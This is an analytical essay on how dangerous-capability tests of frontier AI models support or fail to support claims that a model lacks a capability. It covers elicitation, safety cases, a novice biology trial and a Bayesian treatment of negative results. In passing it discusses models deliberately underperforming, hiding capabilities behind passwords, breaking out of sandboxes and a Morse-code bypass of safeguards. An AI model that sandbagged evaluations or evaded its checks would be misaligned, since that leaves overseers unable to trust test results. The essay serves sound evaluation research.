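# Withheld elicitation methods and claims that an AI model lacks a dangerous capability

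## Dangerous-capability tests and the argument in outline

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a computer network or making a biological weapon. The companies that build the most advanced models run these tests before release and publish the results in a model report, which some call a system card or model card. Outside bodies run further tests. Both often publish a result but withhold part of the method, because a prompt or program that draws out a dangerous skill could also help an attacker. Readers then have to judge the result without knowing exactly how the testers got it, and it may matter a good deal whether the testers concluded that the model has the capability or that it lacks it.

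AI models are tested for dangerous capabilities because they pick up skills in training that their developers neither intended nor foresaw. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues made this case in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), an early and full account of such testing. They distinguished whether a model has a dangerous capability from whether it tends to use its capabilities harmfully. They listed nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, deception, weapons acquisition and building new AI systems. Developers' own safety policies focus on fewer. The most common concerns are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, which also tests models.

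Some of the tests are question sets with an answer key. Others give the model a practical task whose outcome testers can check. For example, OpenAI tested its November 2026 flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine. The model ran code of its choosing on the target in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). When the real task would be dangerous, testers use a harmless substitute. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes the firm Sequitur Research's description of one such substitute, in which the model had to modify the DNA of three benign organisms in simulation and then design an assessment of its own findings.

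Developers test their own models, and outside specialists often test them before release too, usually briefly. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, got access on 26 October, sent preliminary findings four days later, received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, released the same month, was tested by the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The number of outside evaluators varies by risk area. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 had two for biology, three for cybersecurity and none for AI self-improvement, according to the online essay *Independent evaluation bodies must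 make the threshold determinations*.

### From test result to release decision

A finding is positive if the model showed the capability and negative if it did not. A developer may conclude from negative findings that the model lacks the capability, a conclusion called an inability claim.

Test findings affect release decisions through thresholds, levels of capability above which a model needs stronger protection. METR compared twelve developers' policies in December 2025, and nine of them define such thresholds. OpenAI defines two, High and Critical. It must not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and a model that reaches Critical needs safeguards even during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the case, and the company's leadership decides. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that a model must pass a safety review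 before it moves from research to internal use, and again before it moves from internal use to the public.

Under a scheme like this, a developer takes on extra duties only if its model reaches the threshold, so a negative finding saves it time and money. The developer then relies on the inability claim to justify releasing the model without the stronger safeguards.

Developers have written down how hard testers must try to elicit a dangerous capability before claiming that a model lacks it. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which METR quotes, required the company to show that researchers with resources matching those of realistic attackers "cannot elicit sufficiently useful results from the model". Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026. According to *Section 2*, a set of online notes on the first model that Anthropic assessed under version 3, the company now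 emphasizes an overall assessment of risk more and a yes-or-no answer at each threshold less. In its own framework, OpenAI regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may turn out to do in real use. Taken literally, this means that one round of failed attempts cannot by itself establish that a model lacks a capability.

European rules make it almost certain that developers will keep making such claims. Developers who sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, the guidance accompanying the EU's AI Act, must define tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. A signatory therefore always has to defend something close to an inability claim. It must also test with "at least a state-of-the-art level" of elicitation to minimise under-elicitation, which is effort too weak to show what the model can do.

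### What elicitation involves

Elicitation is everything testers do to get a model's best performance on a test. As a harmless example, suppose testers ask a model to draw up a weekly timetable for a school with 30 teachers and a few hundred rules, such as that nobody can be in two rooms at once, chemistry must be taught in the laboratory, and the music teacher can't teach on Wednesdays. A short program can check any finished timetable for clashes.

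The simplest approach is to give the model the rules and ask for a timetable in a single request. The model immediately writes a plausible-looking timetable with eleven clashes. A better prompt tells it to list the rules, then schedule the lessons with the fewest possible slots before the others, and check each day before starting the next. This may reduce the clashes to four. If the model also has a programming environment, it can write a program that searches for a valid timetable instead of working through the rules in prose.

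Testers can go further with a scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes and work in many steps. Here the scaffold would run each draft through the checker, return the list of clashes and prompt the model to fix them, up to a hundred times if necessary. Testers can also run the model, say, fifty separate times and keep the best result. All of this uses computing time, so the budget matters too. The last resort is fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on selected data, in this case a few thousand solved timetables.

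A tester who stopped at the plain request would record a failure, while a colleague who also built the scaffold might record a success with the same model. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance a test obtained and the performance that better elicitation would obtain. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists much the same techniques, plus set-ups in which several copies of a model criticise one another. The institute cites research estimating that the gains are comparable to those from a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. It also describes elicitation as part science and part craft, with methods that transfer poorly between models and tasks, so a team can work hard at it and still miss a method that would have worked.

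In a test of dangerous skills, a model may know the answer and decline to give it. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for approved biology laboratories, has the same weights (the numbers that training fixes and that determine how a model works) as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI changed only the limits on what it answers and who may use it. On a test of hazardous biological knowledge, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the questions and scored 78.3%, while GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% and scored 63.3%, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). The difference in refusals, about 20 points, is large enough to account for the 15-point difference in scores. Both scores are below 80%, OpenAI's indicative mark for High capability on this test, but GPT-Rosalind-6's score rose to 85.0% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer.

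The same article also reports that OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's score on one of SecureBio's biology tests from 61.6% to 59.2%, because the first figure came from a run with web search and the comparison models were tested without it.

### Where inability claims still carry weight

Until 2025 the leading developers held that their models lacked dangerous biological capabilities. In May of that year Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, which its policy labels ASL-3. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) said the company could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training who wanted to make biological weapons. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology and chemistry and then did the same with gpt-5-thinking, according to its report on GPT-5. Google DeepMind and xAI made similar concessions that year. By saying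 it is "unable to rule out" a capability or has "decided to treat" a model as capable, a company gives up the claim that the model lacks the capability without reporting that it found the capability. The case for release then rests on safeguards, chiefly filters against dangerous answers and security against theft of the model.

Claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability have since moved to higher thresholds. Anthropic now uses two for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. It has CB-2 capabilities if it could functionally replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In September 2026 Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Claude Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities but "falls short" of CB-2. It also placed Claude Opus 5 in July and Mythos 5.2 in November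 between the two thresholds.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the November decision on CB-2 but wants to know what result would have led to the opposite decision. The evidence he quotes from Anthropic's report is mixed. In a trial with teams of specialists, no submission had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But 13 of the 16 participants who worked on a problem about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, said they could not have finished within the 16 hours without the model.

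The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic changed its threshold from AI that could "significantly help" people seeking novel weapons to AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic accepts that its models may give such people significant uplift, but holds that they do not meet the new threshold. Because the new threshold is harder to meet, the claim that a model lacks the capability is easier to defend.

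In 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 was below Critical in cybersecurity. Two of its versions could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits, but in testing they could not carry out a whole attack autonomously. Later that year the company placed a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, at Critical. This does not refute the judgement about GPT-5.6, but the claim that OpenAI's best model was below Critical was soon out of date. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's current position on the November models. Both versions are at Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. Astra is also at High in AI self-improvement, while the lighter Sol "does not reach the High threshold". Neither reaches Critical in biology, though OpenAI has begun to prepare for a model that does.

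Anthropic said in its July report on Opus 5 that the model was not close to substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers. Thezvi objects to the company's similar decision on Mythos 5.2, citing METR's estimate that AI already speeds up AI research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times, although that estimate concerned a different internal model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also relies on a claim about limited capabilities in its argument about misaligned models, which it describes as "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities".

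### An invented report and a numbered argument

Infobae reports a negative finding from the security firm Irregular's tests of GPT-6.2. No model managed to attack a fully protected target or solve any of the 15 hardest challenges.

In an invented example, a developer tests a new model on 40 tasks that each require a certain dangerous capability, and the model solves none of them. The developer publishes a report concluding that the model lacks the capability. For security reasons, it withholds the prompts, the tools, the scaffold, the number of attempts, the computing budget and the details of any fine-tuning. The example uses a score of zero because that result looks most like inability.

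Someone who reads this report knows the score and knows who published it. She does not know whether the testers stopped at the equivalent of "write me a timetable" or spent three months on a scaffold. The argument about her position has five premises:

1. A test result depends on the model and on the elicitation.
2. A success shows the capability, however the testers obtained it.
3. A failure can come from the model or from weak elicitation.
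4. Telling these two causes apart requires knowledge of the elicitation.
5. A reader without that knowledge must rely on trust or on prior belief.

The conclusion is that secrecy about elicitation costs a positive finding little and a negative finding much.

The half of the conclusion about positive findings follows from premises 1 and 2. If the checker finds no clash in the school's timetable, the headteacher can tell, without reading the prompt, that the timetable works. The half about negative findings follows from premises 1, 3, 4 and 5. A score of 0 of 40 could mean that the model could not do the tasks, or that it could have done some of them for more skilful testers. The developer has withheld the details that would help the reader choose between these explanations. Unless she takes the developer's word that its effort was good enough, she is left with what she believed about such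 models before she opened the report.

People may well accept some of these premises and reject others. A developer might answer premise 4 by arguing that the 40 tasks were easy enough for a capable model to solve some of them even with a clumsy prompt. Someone who doubts premise 2 might ask whether a successful model found the answers online, or whether a human expert did the hard part. The whole argument also relies on the word "capability", and people don't all agree on what it means for a model to have one. If a model succeeds only after fine-tuning, or once in a thousand attempts, it is hard to say whether it could do the task all along.

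## What it means to say that a model lacks a capability

Someone who says that a model "cannot" do something may be making one of three claims. The first, a claim about the test, is that the model failed the test it was given. The second, a claim about the actor (the field's word for anyone who might misuse a model), is that nobody with a certain level of skill, money and access could get the model to succeed. The third, a claim about the model itself, is that it would fail whatever anyone did with it. Evidence that would settle one of these claims can be nearly useless for another.

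A claim about the test is easy to support. The developer in the invented report gave its model 40 tasks, and the model solved none. The logs record this, and anyone with the same tasks, prompts and tools could repeat the test. A reader without those materials has to trust the developer to have reported the score honestly, but she doesn't have to judge the testers' skill. However, she learns little about danger from the claim, because an attacker won't limit himself to the testers' prompts.

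Suppose the developer claims instead that two programmers with $50,000, six months and an ordinary paid account could not get the model to solve any of the tasks. The developer then has to describe those programmers and show that its own testers did at least as well as they would have. If the testers spent three months on a scaffold and fine-tuned the model on relevant examples, a score of zero supports the claim fairly well. If they typed in each task once and recorded the answer, the score hardly supports the claim, because the programmers would have got further than that in one afternoon. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required this sort of evidence, in that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources had to try and fail.

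A claim that the model itself lacks a capability has to cover prompts that nobody has written and scaffolds that nobody has invented. A program's design can occasionally prove such a claim. For example, a chess engine that can only output chess moves can't write a computer virus. But a language model can output any text, so its design doesn't rule out the capability in this way. Testing covers only the methods that somebody thought of, so the developer could run 4,000 tasks instead of 40 and still not establish the claim.

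### Lower bounds and upper bounds

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, argue that when a model completes a task, testers know for certain that it can do at least that much. The result is therefore a lower bound on the model's capabilities. But a model that correctly answers 60% of a standard set of security questions will probably do about as well on further questions from that set, while it may perform quite differently, and possibly much better, in a real network.

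Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests cannot establish an upper bound on a model's skill, meaning a level that the model certainly does not exceed. Nobody has a principled method for checking whether testers have elicited a model's best performance. More training, a new scaffold or a new way of interacting with the model may let it succeed at tasks it had failed. Barnett and Thiergart cite a case in which a new scaffold let a model exploit many software flaws of a kind it had mostly failed to exploit before. Models can also learn from material they see during a task (in-context learning), so a model that narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task might learn what it lacks while doing the task.

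Most of this is hard to dispute, but the conclusion that failed tests cannot prove a capability is absent is more secure than the conclusion that they are not strong evidence of its absence. Searching a house cannot prove that an object isn't there, but failing to find a piano is excellent evidence that there isn't one, while failing to find a contact lens is poor evidence, because a searcher is much more likely to find a piano if it is there. Barnett and Thiergart leave some room for this, since they write only that a failed test is not strong evidence "on its own".

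They also concede that, to find out whether people could misuse an existing model, testers need to discover only what human attackers could get out of it. Testers may have advantages over attackers, such as permission to fine-tune the model or access to a version without safety training. With those advantages they can probably outperform amateurs. They may not be able to outperform a government, and because much of what governments can do is classified, testers don't know what they would have to beat. Sophisticated attackers might not bother with a model that is no better than their own staff, unless it saves them money or lets them work on a much larger scale.

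In practice, Barnett and Thiergart think it extremely likely that current tests overlook important routes of attack or fail to draw out a model's full abilities. The testers' advantages also disappear if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them. The concession doesn't cover a model that acts on its own towards goals its developers never intended, because it might use abilities that no human tester had drawn out.

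So they rule out support for a claim about the model itself. They allow that a developer could support a claim about a weak actor, though they doubt that anyone has yet done so. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly states that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. Its example is a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to people who asked in Morse code, a failure of safeguards that nobody noticed until after release.

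### An inability argument for cyberattacks

A developer that wants to defend a claim about an actor can at least write down everything the claim depends on. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, did this for cyberattacks. They come from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK institute that is now the AI Security Institute. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable, and engineers have long written them for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft. This one argues that a model would not raise cyber risk unacceptably even with no safeguards at all, because it isn't capable enough. Its authors also list "defeaters", the ways in which each step could fail. Slightly condensed, the premises are these:

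1. Familiar kinds of attack and new kinds of attack together make up all the cyber risk. The developer can test for familiar kinds. For new kinds it has to monitor use after release, revise the safety case if something turns up, and be able to take the model offline quickly. Harm could outrun the monitoring, and companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.
2. The developer has found the easiest ways in which the model could cause unacceptable harm. Each combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a technical non-expert uses the model to find or exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice" would. If the model can't help with the easiest attacks, it presumably can't help with harder ones. But governments keep some methods of attack secret, so the developer's list may have gaps.
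3. The test tasks are good substitutes for the attack. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, hacking puzzles in which the solver has to find a hidden string. The developer needs experiments or expert judgement to show that the puzzles resemble real work and that the pass mark matches an apprentice's skill. It may be tempted to choose puzzles that its model does badly on.
4. The test set-ups cover the ways in which an attacker would use the model. He might chat with it while he works, or he might build an agent that works by itself and does better than he could by chatting.
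5. The model scored below the pass mark.
6. The testers did not under-elicit. They could have done so through lack of effort, or the model could have deliberately underperformed.

In the invented report, the score of 0 of 40 supports only the fifth premise. A reader could not judge the sixth without the details that the developer withheld.

Goemans and colleagues match the required elicitation effort to the attacker. For a beginner, modest elicitation may be enough. For a sophisticated attacker, testers should use state-of-the-art methods and keep improving the prompts, tools, scaffold and fine-tuning until they see no more spurious failures and further work brings little gain. Testers should also watch public leaderboards for new methods, and independent reviewers should read the documentation and the transcripts of individual runs. Even this can fall short, because other people may keep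 their improvements private, and a state may own a private collection of software vulnerabilities that would make far better training data than anything the testers have. Goemans and colleagues therefore set the pass mark well below the dangerous level, so that some improvement after release would not make the model dangerous.

The paper gives no evidence for three of its assumptions. The first, that every attack is either familiar or new, needs none because it is true by logic. The other two are that only the choice of tasks and the pass mark matter in judging whether the tasks are good substitutes, and that lack of effort and deliberate underperformance are the only important causes of under-elicitation. The paper describes its template as a proof of concept, accepts that some of the template's claims could be false, and suggests that developers might attach probabilities to the claims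 instead of treating each one as true. For example, a developer that was 95% confident in each of the six premises, and whose doubts about them were independent, would be only about 74% confident that all six were true.

This only partly answers Barnett and Thiergart. It avoids their main objection, because an argument about a technical non-expert doesn't need an upper bound on what the model can do. But the developer still has to decide that its testers have done enough, and diminishing returns show only that the testers have got most of what they can out of the methods they know. Somebody could publish a much better scaffold a week later. A low pass mark protects against a small improvement in elicitation, but no one can say in advance how large the improvement will be.

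### When failed attempts say something about attackers

*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer's evaluation as a lower bound and says that elicitation bounds risk only under strong assumptions. The most obvious assumption is that the testers, who stand in for the attackers, are at least as good as the attackers. Whether they are depends largely on each side's labour, tools and data. Ten experienced engineers who work for two months on a version of the model that never refuses will probably get more out of it than one amateur with a paid account, but probably not more than a well-funded intelligence agency.

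The comparison also has to remain true after the test. A team that fails in March with the best scaffolds available has shown little about what attackers could do in December. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can repeat the tests as methods improve and restrict the model if the results get worse. Once a developer has published the weights, it cannot take them back, so its testers would need to stand in for everyone who will ever download the model. No team can do that, because some of those people will use methods that don't exist yet.

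If the testers rely on fine-tuning, they also need good examples to train on. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt and Roger (2024) measured how well fine-tuning recovers capabilities a model is known to have. They trained models to hide some capabilities unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover them without it. A few high-quality demonstrations were often enough to recover the capabilities fully. Training on one hidden capability could also recover others, including some locked with a different password.

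This is encouraging for testers, but the researchers had hidden these capabilities themselves, and a capability that is hard to elicit for some other reason may be harder to recover. Greenblatt and Roger warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable when good demonstrations are unavailable, for example because the model is better at the task than the people who would write them. A model might also do badly by copying human demonstrations when it could have succeeded with a different strategy the testers never considered, a possibility that Goemans and colleagues also mention.

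### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Testers can avoid some of this guesswork by recruiting people and measuring what they achieve with a model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates and all with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in a laboratory on five tasks that together model the process of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers.

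The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks, which four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) achieved. Someone could easily report this as a finding that AI models could not help novices with such work.

Too few participants succeeded to show whether AI access helped or hindered them. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, which is compatible with either a large hindrance or a large benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would succeed. At the lower rates they saw, they calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Other results leaned towards some benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded, a difference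 just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI help multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Even a trial ten times as large would have measured only what novices with this training got out of these models. The participants had four hours of training in using a language model. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, although they were doing bench work and the models could examine photographs. In the cloning task, the models often gave them wrong genetic sequences and reagents, and novices would struggle to notice such errors or ask the question that would expose them. An experienced biologist might have got correct answers from the same models, and so might a novice with software that checked each sequence. But participants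 who used the models more did no better at cell culture, so the problem was not simply too little use.

The trial therefore supports a weak claim about an actor: a novice with a few hours' training and the models of mid-2025 probably gained at most a modest advantage in eight weeks. The paper warns against using the trial as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk" or of what people could do with extra scaffolding and tools. The trial provides very little evidence about the most those models could have done, and even less about the models of late 2026.

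### Revealing a capability or teaching it

Suppose the developer's model fails all 40 tasks with every prompt and scaffold the testers can devise. The testers then fine-tune it on a large specialist dataset, and it solves 25 of the tasks. Did the model have the capability before fine-tuning?

If a model can do a task only after testers train it, one view is that it lacked the capability before and the testers taught it. Similarly, someone who passes a Portuguese exam after three years of lessons could not speak Portuguese before them. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) uses a similar definition. It treats a capability as present if the model's average performance, over a range of similar questions and prompts, is significantly above a baseline and survives small changes in wording. It distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which the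 model can acquire only through explicit training. This definition would also classify a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts as lacking the capability, which is a problem if an attacker can make a thousand attempts.

The other answer is that, for the purposes of risk, the model had the capability, or near enough. A thief who steals the weights can fine-tune them, and it makes no difference to him whether this reveals an existing capability or teaches a new one. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes roughly this view. It defines elicitation as finding the score that the model would reach with as much fine-tuning, prompting and extra computation as a motivated bad actor would use. Without some limit of that kind, almost any large model would count as dangerous, because testers could train it on the solutions to the 40 tasks.

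The two answers would matter less if we could measure how much the training had added. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to do it. They start from the number of bits needed to record a correct answer, given the model's own predictions. If the model gives the right answer a probability of one half, recording it costs 1 bit. If it gives it one chance in 64, recording it costs 6 bits. The testers train the model on one example after another, and each time they note the cost just before the model learns from that example. They subtract the average cost per answer that the finished model still has on new examples, and add up the differences:

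excess description length = sum over all training examples of (cost before learning from the example − average cost for the finished model)

Two hypothetical models both begin at 6 bits per answer and end at 1. The first drops to 1 bit after a single example and stays there, so its total excess over that final level is 5 bits. The second improves steadily over 1,000 examples, with an average excess of 2.5 bits, so its total is about 2,500 bits. Both models have the same scores before and after training, but the first seems to have needed only a hint, while the second had to learn the subject.

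A single example can be enough to elicit a capability, because a model may be able to respond in several ways and the prompt may not make clear which one the tester wants. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", it might reply that this is a simple addition problem, until an example shows that the tester wants a number. In experiments on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and other tasks, *Bits That Count* reports that eliciting an existing capability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* similarly reports that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters, out of the millions or billions in a model, recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning.

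The difference matters for security because, as Donoway and colleagues point out, people with few resources may be able to bring out a latent capability with very little data and compute, whereas having to teach the model a capability is a higher and more predictable barrier. They also note that a latent capability and an absent one can look identical when testers simply ask the model to do the task. A score of 0 out of 40 from plain prompts could therefore reflect either one.

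The measure is limited as evidence that a model lacks a capability. The total depends on the training method as well as on the model and the data. It can be 5 bits, 2,500 or anything in between, so someone has to decide how many bits count as teaching. The measure is most useful when the training works. If the model still fails after training, the measure doesn't show whether another method or a better dataset would have succeeded.

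Like training, a scaffold can add something the model lacked, because it can do part of the task itself. Riegler and colleagues planted nine security flaws in a small program and built a pipeline around a very small language model to find them. The full pipeline found all nine. When they removed the hand-written components, the same model could not produce an input that triggered any of the flaws, although it did point to two of the faulty lines. The pipeline's success had come almost entirely from conventional pattern matching and ready-made test inputs. The researchers had refined the pipeline on these same nine flaws, so the perfect score means little, but the difference between the two set-ups is large. They conclude that capability belongs to the model, the scaffold and the test procedure together. Someone worried about attackers would still want to know that a person with a laptop could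 find all nine flaws, but keeping this model from an attacker would do little to prevent that.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind accepts that testers can always find some way to improve a model's performance, and so "there is no clear boundary about how much elicitation should be done". Testers could put in more effort than an attacker would, but Google DeepMind judges this probably too conservative and not a good use of effort. Barnett and Thiergart, by contrast, hold that tests for misuse work only if the testers outdo the attackers. They are surely right about the evidence. A developer may have good reasons to stop early, but if it tries less hard than the attacker it has in mind, its failure to elicit a capability is weak evidence that the attacker would fail too.

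A developer cannot defend a claim about all possible elicitation, however carefully it draws the boundary. A claim about a particular actor does not need a sharp boundary, as long as the developer states how much data, money and skill it assumes the actor has. If the developer in the invented report had fine-tuned its model on only 300 examples, it could say with some justification that the model is no use for these tasks to anyone with 300 examples and ordinary skill. The result would not show whether someone with 30,000 examples could succeed.

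## How much a success and a failure each tell a reader

The score of 0 of 40 in the invented report should make a reader less confident that the model has the capability. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the size of the change. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 50% is the same as even odds, and a probability of 80% is the same as odds of 4 to 1. The rule is:

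odds after the result = odds before the result × (probability of the result if the model has the capability ÷ probability of the result if it lacks it)

"Capability" needs a definite meaning here. For example, a model could count as having the capability if two programmers with $50,000 and six months could get it to do the tasks. The simplest calculation treats the whole test as a single success or failure. The test's sensitivity, q, is the probability of a success if the model has the capability, and its false-positive rate, e, is the probability of a success if the model lacks it. A success therefore multiplies the odds that the model has the capability by q/e, and a failure multiplies them by (1 − q)/(1 − e).

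Suppose that 1,000 of 2,000 models have the capability. A skilled team tests them all, with a sensitivity (q) of 0.9 and a false-positive rate (e) of 0.01. It gets a success from 900 of the capable models and 10 of the others, so 98.9% of the models that succeed have the capability. The other 100 capable models fail, as do 990 incapable ones, so 9.2% of the models that fail have the capability too. A clumsy team has the same false-positive rate but a sensitivity of only 0.3. It gets 310 successes, of which 300 (96.8%) come from capable models, and 1,690 failures, of which 700 (41.4%) come from capable models.

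| Who did the testing | Probability of capability after a success | Probability of capability after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled team (q = 0.9) | 98.9% | 9.2% |
| Clumsy team (q = 0.3) | 96.8% | 41.4% |
| Equally likely to be either | 98.4% | 28.8% |

The last row applies to the reader of the invented report, because the developer has withheld whatever would let her judge its testers. If she considers the two teams equally likely beforehand, a failure leaves her with a 28.8% probability that the model has the capability. This is a little above the midpoint between 9.2% and 41.4%, because a failure also raises the probability that the testers were the clumsy team from 50% to 61%.

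If the developer published its methods after a failure, showing the reader which team had done the work, her estimate would fall to 9.2% or rise to 41.4%. After a success, the same disclosure would move it only from 98.4% to 98.9% or 96.8%. Not knowing q therefore matters much more after a failure than after a success.

The 28.8% also depends on her giving the two teams equal weight, which she need not do. Two readers who start with the same opinion of the model can read the same report and reach different estimates. After the failure, one who trusts the developer and is 90% sure that its testers were skilled would put the probability that the model has the capability at 13.9%, while one who is 90% sure that they were clumsy would put it at 39.3%. Had the model succeeded, their estimates would have been 98.8% and 97.3%, respectively.

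Premise 5 of the argument, that a reader who doesn't know the elicitation method must rely on trust or prior belief, is therefore slightly too strong. Even the distrustful reader lowered her probability that the model has the capability from 50% to 39.3%. A failure lowers that probability whenever the test is more likely to report the capability in a model that has it than in one that doesn't, and almost any serious test meets that condition. She still has to rely on trust to decide how much to lower it.

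### What the asymmetry depends on

The asymmetry between successes and failures comes from the assumption that the reader knows e is small but doesn't know q, not from Bayes' rule itself. It would be reversed if she knew that q was 0.99 but couldn't tell whether e was 0.01 or 0.3, perhaps because she suspected that the model had seen the answers in training. After a failure, her probability that the model has the capability would be 1.0% or 1.4%, so not knowing e would hardly matter. After a success, it would be anywhere from 77% to 99%.

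With a mediocre false-positive rate of e = 0.2, a success leaves the reader 82% confident that the model has the capability if the testers were skilled, but only 60% confident if they were clumsy. She would therefore want to know the elicitation method after a success too. A positive finding loses little from a withheld method only if false positives are rare or a reader can rule them out without seeing the method.

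Her starting confidence also matters. A reader who was 90% confident that the model had the capability, perhaps because its predecessor nearly did, would drop to 48% if the skilled team failed, but only to 86% if the clumsy team did.

### Why more tasks do not repair a shared flaw

The same people usually run all the tasks with the same prompts, tools and scaffold, so forty failures are not independent and may not be much stronger evidence than one. For example, if the scaffold cuts off the model's output after two hundred words, the model may fail every task for that reason.

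Let w be the probability that the set-up is broken in a way that makes even a capable model fail everything. If the set-up works, a capable model solves each task with probability s. Ignoring false positives, a failure on all n tasks multiplies the odds of capability by

w + (1 − w)(1 − s)ⁿ

The second term shrinks towards zero as the testers add tasks. The first doesn't change, so the whole expression never falls below w.

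Suppose that a capable model would solve one task in twenty (s = 0.05) with a working set-up, and that the reader starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the model is capable. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that the set-up is broken, her estimate that the model is capable falls to 28% after 40 failures and 23% after 100, and is still 23% after 1,000. If she thinks there is only a 2% chance that the set-up is broken, her estimate falls to 13% after 40 failures, 2.5% after 100 and 2.0% after 1,000. Adding tasks helps up to a point, but after that the developer can lower her estimate further only by showing that its set-up works.

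In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) apply the same formula to software that checks whether a large number is prime, which many encryption systems need to do. Each round of a standard check wrongly accepts a non-prime number at most one time in four, so the probability that k rounds are all wrong should be at most 4⁻ᵏ. Software designers repeat the check until this figure is as small as 2⁻¹²⁸. However, a stray memory error can change the program so that it accepts every number. Gunn and colleagues put the chance of such an error at 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ for a program that has been in memory for a month. That is more than a trillion trillion times the error rate the designers thought they had achieved, and further rounds do not reduce it.

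They also consider a police identity parade in which each witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. If there is a 1% chance that the parade is biased, so that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time whether or not he is guilty, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of his guilt to 95%. From the fourth witness on, each unanimous identification lowers that probability, because witnesses with fallible memories would be unlikely to keep agreeing if the parade were fair.

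A score of zero can also be suspiciously low. On a 40-question multiple-choice test with four options per question, a model that knows nothing should get about 10 questions right by guessing, and it has only about one chance in 100,000 of getting none. A tester who sees 0 of 40 on such a test should suspect a fault in the program that reads the answers. The tasks in the invented report involve breaking into networks, which a model can't do by guessing among four options. A model without the capability would score zero on them, and so would a capable model in a broken set-up, so a tester can't tell from the score alone that the set-up is broken.

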